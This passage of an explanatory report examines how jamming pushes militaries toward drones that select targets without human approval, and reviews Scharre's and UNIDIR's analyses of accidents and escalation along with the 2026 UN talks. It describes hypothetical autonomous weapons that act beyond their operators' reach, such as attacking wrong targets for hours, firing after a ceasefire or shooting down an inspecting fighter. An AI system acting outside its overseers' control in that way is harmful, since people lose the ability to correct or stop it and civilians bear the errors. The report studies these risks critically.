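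### Other answers to jamming

Armies can also respond to jamming by protecting the link, which keeps a human in control.

The most successful method so far is the fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone as it flies. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) estimates that 32 per cent of Ukraine's drones and 24 per cent of Russia's use one. These are rough figures of unclear origin, but if they are even half right, far more drones avoided jamming in early 2026 by using a cable than by using AI targeting. However, the cable can snag or break, and its weight means the drone can carry less explosive or battery. It also limits the drone's range to the length of the cable, which may be many kilometres but is far less than the range of a Hornet.

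Another response is to change frequency. A jammer with fixed power has to divide it among all the channels it covers, so covering ten times as many leaves a tenth of the power for each. The defender can build more jammers, or listen for the new channel and jam that. According to an analyst interviewed by Army Technology, countermeasures can make even the best drones obsolete within weeks.

A relay drone passes signals between the operator and the attacking drone, so the attacking drone can receive them from nearby. In the earlier example, the signal from a jammer one kilometre from the drone was a hundred times stronger than the signal from an operator ten kilometres away. A relay one kilometre from the drone would make the two signals equally strong. But a relay is an extra aircraft to buy and fly, the enemy can shoot it down, and reaching 200 kilometres would take either a chain of relays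 or one flying very high.

Careful planning can also reduce losses to jamming. Petraeus and Flanagan describe an assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 in which a Ukrainian brigade used only uncrewed ground vehicles and drones, with people controlling all of them remotely. The brigade lost none to jamming, which Petraeus and Flanagan attribute to planning and disciplined communications.

These methods work best over short distances, where a human can stay close or connected by cable. They relieve much of the pressure on FPV drones at the front, but much less on drones that hunt supply trucks far behind it. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, concludes that AI guidance makes a drone immune to jamming because the drone no longer needs a link, and that Russia had not kept pace by mid-2026. Cables cannot give long-range drones comparable protection from jamming.

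### What Scharre and others now expect

Scharre has talked more about speed and scale than about jamming in recent years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Luisa Rodriguez asked him why militaries would take humans out of the loop. He answered that the decision will depend on what works on the battlefield, and cited Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who had asked how the United States would respond if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that made worse decisions but made them faster. Work's question is about both speed and fear of rivals, and Scharre did not mention jamming in his answer.

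When he did bring up communications, he reached nearly the opposite conclusion from *Army of None*. He expects that some people will have to stay near the front and control robots over short-range links, because long-range links are hard to protect. Jamming may therefore bring human operators closer to the front, and back into danger, rather than remove them from control.

Scharre also questions the fear that rivals will adopt full autonomy. According to Work, authoritarian governments will naturally prefer full automation because they do not trust their own people. Scharre says he often hears this about China in Washington but not from Chinese officers, who tell him they are sceptical of AI and want to keep control. If he is right, the assumption he once identified as the chief rationale for full autonomy may rest on a misreading of China.

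He told Rodriguez to expect isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, with wider use after perhaps fifteen or twenty. He sees the slowness of military organisations as the biggest barrier. This forecast could soon turn out to be too cautious because of the Hornet. It would still hold if operators had picked the targets for most of the 10,000 drones, but if the drones' software had picked them, autonomous weapons would already be in large-scale use.

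Petraeus and Flanagan expect much faster change. They give speed and jamming equal weight as reasons for autonomy, and warn that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". They write that Ukrainian crews now launch drones knowing that the enemy will jam or spoof the link within minutes, so success depends on what the crews programmed beforehand. They want commanders to set limits in advance on areas, times and types of target, and to keep certain decisions for humans.

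Their own example shows how hard that will be under jamming. A commander might let drones attack any armoured vehicle in a corridor, but require a human to confirm targets within 500 metres of a hospital or school. A drone that has lost its link cannot ask for confirmation, so it would have to spare vehicles in those areas. An enemy with a jammer could protect its tanks by parking them next to a school, unless the commander had told the drones to attack without confirmation.

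## Accidents, loss of control and escalation when nobody can intervene

Jamming gives armed forces a reason to let a drone choose its own targets, but it also prevents them from stopping the drone if it chooses badly. In his 2016 report for CNAS, Scharre explains that to control an autonomous machine, its operators must be able to predict what it will do and correct it when their prediction is wrong. Without a communications link, they can rely only on the prediction they made before launch, and the enemy will try to make the drone behave differently by using decoys and false signals.

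### Damage potential

The Pentagon uses the term "unintended engagement" for an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to hit. Scharre compares how bad such attacks could become by their damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before a human can correct it. It rises with the hazard of the task, the time until correction, the rate of attack, the ammunition carried and the area the weapon can reach. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

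Mistakes take longer to correct when the communications link is lost. An operator who approves every shot can stop after the first mistake, but a weapon that nobody can reach can repeat the mistake until it lands, crashes or runs out of ammunition.

Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that hunt radars, two real and two imaginary. All four could use the same sensor and software, and in each case the software starts mistaking friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

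| Weapon | How it searches | What it could wrongly hit before a human can step in |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile (semi-autonomous) | About 4.5 minutes, towards a known or likely radar | One object, near the radar the crew aimed at |
| Harpy loitering munition (fully autonomous) | More than 2.5 hours over a wide area | One object, anywhere in that area |
| Reusable drone whose operator approves each shot | Many hours over a wide area | One object per approval |
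| Reusable drone that needs no approval | Many hours over a wide area | As many objects as it has missiles |

The Harpy searches for more than thirty times as long as the HARM, so it has many more chances to find something it should not attack. A HARM crew can check whether the radar it is targeting is in a town, while a Harpy crew can only judge whether radars in the area are generally worth attacking. Once the crews learn of the fault, they can stop launching Harpies, but they may not be able to recall those already in the air.

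The two drones differ only in whether a human approves each shot. Scharre writes that a military might prefer the fully autonomous one if it expected to have no communications, not even a short-range link to a crewed aircraft. Such a drone might stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours and roam thousands of miles.

He then points out that a flaw in one weapon would affect every weapon of the same type, because they all run identical software. If twenty of the autonomous drones each carried four missiles, one shared flaw could cause up to eighty wrong attacks. Twenty human operators would be unlikely to all make the same mistake at the same time. But when eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all of them suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line, a problem the testers had not anticipated.

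A weapon with a high damage potential is not necessarily more dangerous on average. Suppose the autonomous drone failed on one mission in a thousand and fired all four missiles at wrong targets, while a drone with a tired operator hit one wrong target on every hundredth mission. The autonomous drone would average 4 wrong attacks per thousand missions, compared with 10 for the other drone. Scharre accepts that autonomous weapons might fail less often than human-controlled ones, but he worries that their failures could come all at once. Eighty mistakes in an afternoon may overwhelm a commander who could cope with ten spread over many missions.

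A weapon can also cause trouble without hitting anything. John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher, suggested to Scharre that an armed drone that no longer obeys commands is like a mad guard dog. The drone's own side would have to stay out of the area.

### Three seconds over Serbia

A strike in the Kosovo war shows how a working communications link lets an operator redirect a weapon after launch. On 17 April 1999, the crews of two American F-15Es set out to destroy a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. One crew launched an AGM-130, which an officer in the aircraft steers using video from a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable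 radar.

Scharre separates three jobs the officer was doing: steering the weapon, judging whether the attack was justified, and standing ready to call it off. Software can take over the steering. A GPS-guided bomb can reach its coordinates without help, but a link would still let a person see the church and divert the bomb. If jamming had cut that link, the bomb would have continued towards its coordinates.

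Even a poor link might have been enough. The link that DARPA planned for its CODE drones could carry a picture about every two seconds, so it would have delivered six pictures in the last twelve seconds. At a tenth of that speed, the first picture would have arrived after the explosion.

The case is less clear for a weapon that attacks only targets it recognises. A Harpy might not have attacked the church, because it would have detected no radar signal there, but it would have attacked a radar transmitting from the churchyard.

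### Normal accidents

UNIDIR's researchers looked at a wider range of failures in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). They thought diplomats had concentrated on who is responsible when a machine attacks and had neglected accidents, which can happen even when responsibility is clear. They define an accident as a failure that harms people the operators did not mean to harm, or harms people at a time or place the operators did not intend. The causes they list include jamming and changes in the situation after launch. If two governments agree a ceasefire while a drone is out of contact, the drone can cause an accident by attacking the kind of target its operators sent it to attack.

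UNIDIR expects accidents based on a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that complex, tightly linked systems will eventually fail, however well people run them, and he called these failures normal accidents. Complexity hides how one part affects another, and tight links let a fault spread before anyone can interrupt it.

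At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Another valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

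The operators at least had two hours and twenty minutes to work through the gauges, and nobody died. When a weapon has lost its communications link, no operator can diagnose the fault. People lose the slack they use to recover from a surprise, so jamming makes a normal accident harder to contain even when it did not help cause the accident.

Better engineering reduces faults but is unlikely to remove them all. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, though rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to 0.1 to 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code. Even at the lower rates, it would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would presumably be harmless.

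Normal accident theory doesn't give an accident rate, so it is of limited use to a commander deciding whether to launch. The agreement between Scharre and UNIDIR is also weaker support than it looks, because they did not work independently. Borrie commented on Scharre's report, and Scharre took part in the expert meeting that UNIDIR's paper drew on.

Scharre's proposed remedy is to pair software that does the precise work with a human who can step in. UNIDIR doubts that this would be enough on its own, citing aerospace research in which automation sometimes increased people's workload and left them struggling to understand what the machine was doing.

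American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the incidents provide evidence for both sides of the debate. On 24 March, a battery's software mistook a British Tornado for a missile, and the system for identifying friendly aircraft failed. The human operator approved the shot, which killed the crew. The Army then kept its batteries on standby. On 2 April, interference produced a false missile track, and an operator brought a battery to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired, and its missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

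Scharre writes that humans were in the loop both times, but by his own definitions the second battery was a supervised autonomous weapon. He argues that a Patriot nobody could stop might have repeated the Tornado mistake during the coalition's 41,000 sorties, and that people kept two accidents from becoming many. That is plausible, but the precautions taken after the first accident did not prevent the second, even though the crews did not have to deal with a jammed link. Human intervention is more reliable for limiting the damage than for preventing the first wrong shot.

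In the UNIDIR report *Known Unknowns* (2021), Arthur Holland Michel describes how an autonomous system can fail because its data are incomplete, of poor quality, false, or unlike the data its designers used to build and test it. Designers can know that such failures will happen, but not when or in what form. War makes all of these problems worse, since smoke and damage change how things look and an enemy supplies false data on purpose. An operator with a working communications link might notice that the software has labelled a bus as a missile launcher.

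Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli took a broader view of human control in UNIDIR's *The Human Element in Decisions about the Use of Force* (2020). They describe control as something many people exercise at different stages, from political leaders who set a campaign's aims to the staff who plan a strike and the crew who carry it out.

Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, concluded in 2018 that commonly voiced fears about autonomous weapons overstate the operational risk. In his account, armed forces gather intelligence, plan, and check for civilians beforehand, so they do not rely only on the person who pulls the trigger.

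Lewis is right that people may have thought carefully about how a jammed weapon would be used, but the protection this gives fades with time. A check for civilians made ten minutes before an attack is more reliable than one made six hours before, and a drone that searches for hours without a link depends on old checks. His objection is strong for a missile on a short flight to a target that someone has studied, but much weaker for the long searches that make autonomy attractive under jamming.

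### How a jammed drone could start a fight

Because a Harpy cannot return, launching one is already a decision to attack. A reusable drone, however, can patrol before any war has begun. Scharre warns that if such a drone may fire without approval, its owners have handed over the choice of target and potentially the decision to start hostilities. He thinks countries may avoid deploying such drones in peacetime, but finds it entirely plausible that they would in a crisis, because the drone puts no crew at risk, reacts quickly and could protect itself if the enemy jammed its communications.

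Suppose two countries have mobilised, and one flies armed drones along the other's coast. The second country jams them, hoping to stop the spying without firing a shot. If the drones are programmed to defend themselves when they lose their link, the jamming leaves them under the control of their software. A fighter approaches to inspect them, and one drone classifies it as an attacker and shoots it down, though neither government ordered it to. The drone's owner may not know what happened, cannot call back the other drones, and will have trouble convincing anyone that it was a mistake.

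A person might notice that a situation does not make sense. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. The system's satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. A drone's software would respond to such a signal as its programmers had specified.

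Scharre suggests that robots should "shoot second" as a safeguard. A drone can wait until someone has fired at it because it has nobody on board, and its owner can accept losing it more easily than losing a pilot. The rule would have saved the fighter in the example above. It would also rule out firing at a radar merely because it had locked on. An American F-16 pilot did this in Iraq in 2003, and the radar belonged to a friendly Patriot battery.

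The rule depends on the drone correctly detecting that someone has shot at it. The Patriot battery that killed the F/A-18 pilot was responding to a missile that did not exist. A drone under heavy jamming could make a similar error, and a country that wanted an excuse for war could deliberately provoke return fire. Holding fire altogether is safer during a crisis, and at worst the drone is lost.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame about a crisis of this kind run by RAND, an American research organisation. Players representing the United States and its Asian allies confronted players representing China and North Korea in a future where all sides had many autonomous systems. Players switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation.

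One wargame with invented weapons cannot show how likely such escalation is. But it suggests that leaders may give up control to look determined, a motive unrelated to jamming. Speed also contributed to the escalation, and better communications would not have solved that problem.

The stock market has had accidents of that kind even when communications were working. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and more than a thousand of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre points out that war has no outside authority that can halt the fighting in the same way.

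Lost links create a slower danger. A drone without a link can attack the wrong vehicles for hours or keep fighting after a ceasefire, and a connected operator would have had ample time to stop it. The two dangers overlap when a jammed drone defends itself, because even with a link its operator might have only a second or two to object. Protecting communications therefore helps most in long searches and least in rapid exchanges of fire, where the safer course is to stop the weapon from shooting first.

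### Limits that work without a link

When nobody can supervise a weapon in flight, its users can still set limits before launch on what it may do. SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed such limits in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by Boulanin, Neil Davison, Netta Goussac and Moa Peldán Carlsson. These include restrictions on the types of target, how long the weapon operates and the area it covers. Users can also deploy the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out of the area. Human supervision is a further safeguard, and the other limits matter most when supervision is impossible.

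These limits directly reduce damage potential. If the imaginary coastal drone with four missiles could hunt for only one hour within a ten-kilometre square, it could still fire all four missiles at wrong targets, but it could not hit a town fifty kilometres away or attack the next day. A cap of one attack per flight would reduce the worst case to a single wrong target.

The same limits make the drone less useful to a military that wants a Harpy with more missiles. A launcher that drives out of the box is safe from the drone, and the users must know roughly where the launchers are before they draw the box. This makes the drone more like a HARM, which is the purpose of the limits. The limits can fail if jamming of satellite navigation prevents the drone from determining whether it is still inside the box, unless its designers make it stop in that case.

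### What the UN talks had settled by December 2026

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's expert group adopted a report by consensus. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari quotes this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and notes that the description is very broad because it emphasises capability.

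According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its purpose or main function. On that reading, it would cover a drone that normally requires human approval but can find and attack targets on its own when jammed. The chair also said that a weapon still fits the description if people specify only a class of targets and the weapon selects among them. This does not apply to a specific group of targets, such as a formation the attackers have identified themselves.

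The states also agreed that humans must exercise judgement and control, but they did not agree that someone must be able to reach the weapon throughout its mission. Turkey told the meeting that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control. It also held that a weapon may protect itself autonomously within limits that a human has authorised beforehand, which would allow the jammed patrol drone to shoot back. Russia's delegate said at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties that each state should decide for itself what form control takes.

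Earlier drafts dealt with lost links more directly. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026) called for limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks. It also asked states to ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that the weapon could destroy or deactivate itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody could switch off because of jamming would satisfy the clause if it could switch itself off.

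A July 2026 draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported that prohibition, but also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Other objects can stop being military targets before the weapon finds them, as when a bus that carried soldiers in the morning is carrying civilians later in the day.

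During the final week, the chair also changed a passage on predictability. Under the earlier wording, states were to ensure that people understand how a weapon will behave. The chair thought this hard to guarantee, so under the revised wording states were only to ensure that the weapon can be understood, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). This is a significant concession for weapons without a communications link, because prediction is the only form of control their users have left. Austria complained after the adoption that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

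Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The member states met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start negotiations. As Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, but they agreed to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and says the states left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The existing laws of war still apply to a weapon that nobody can supervise or switch off, but the talks produced no binding rule against using one.
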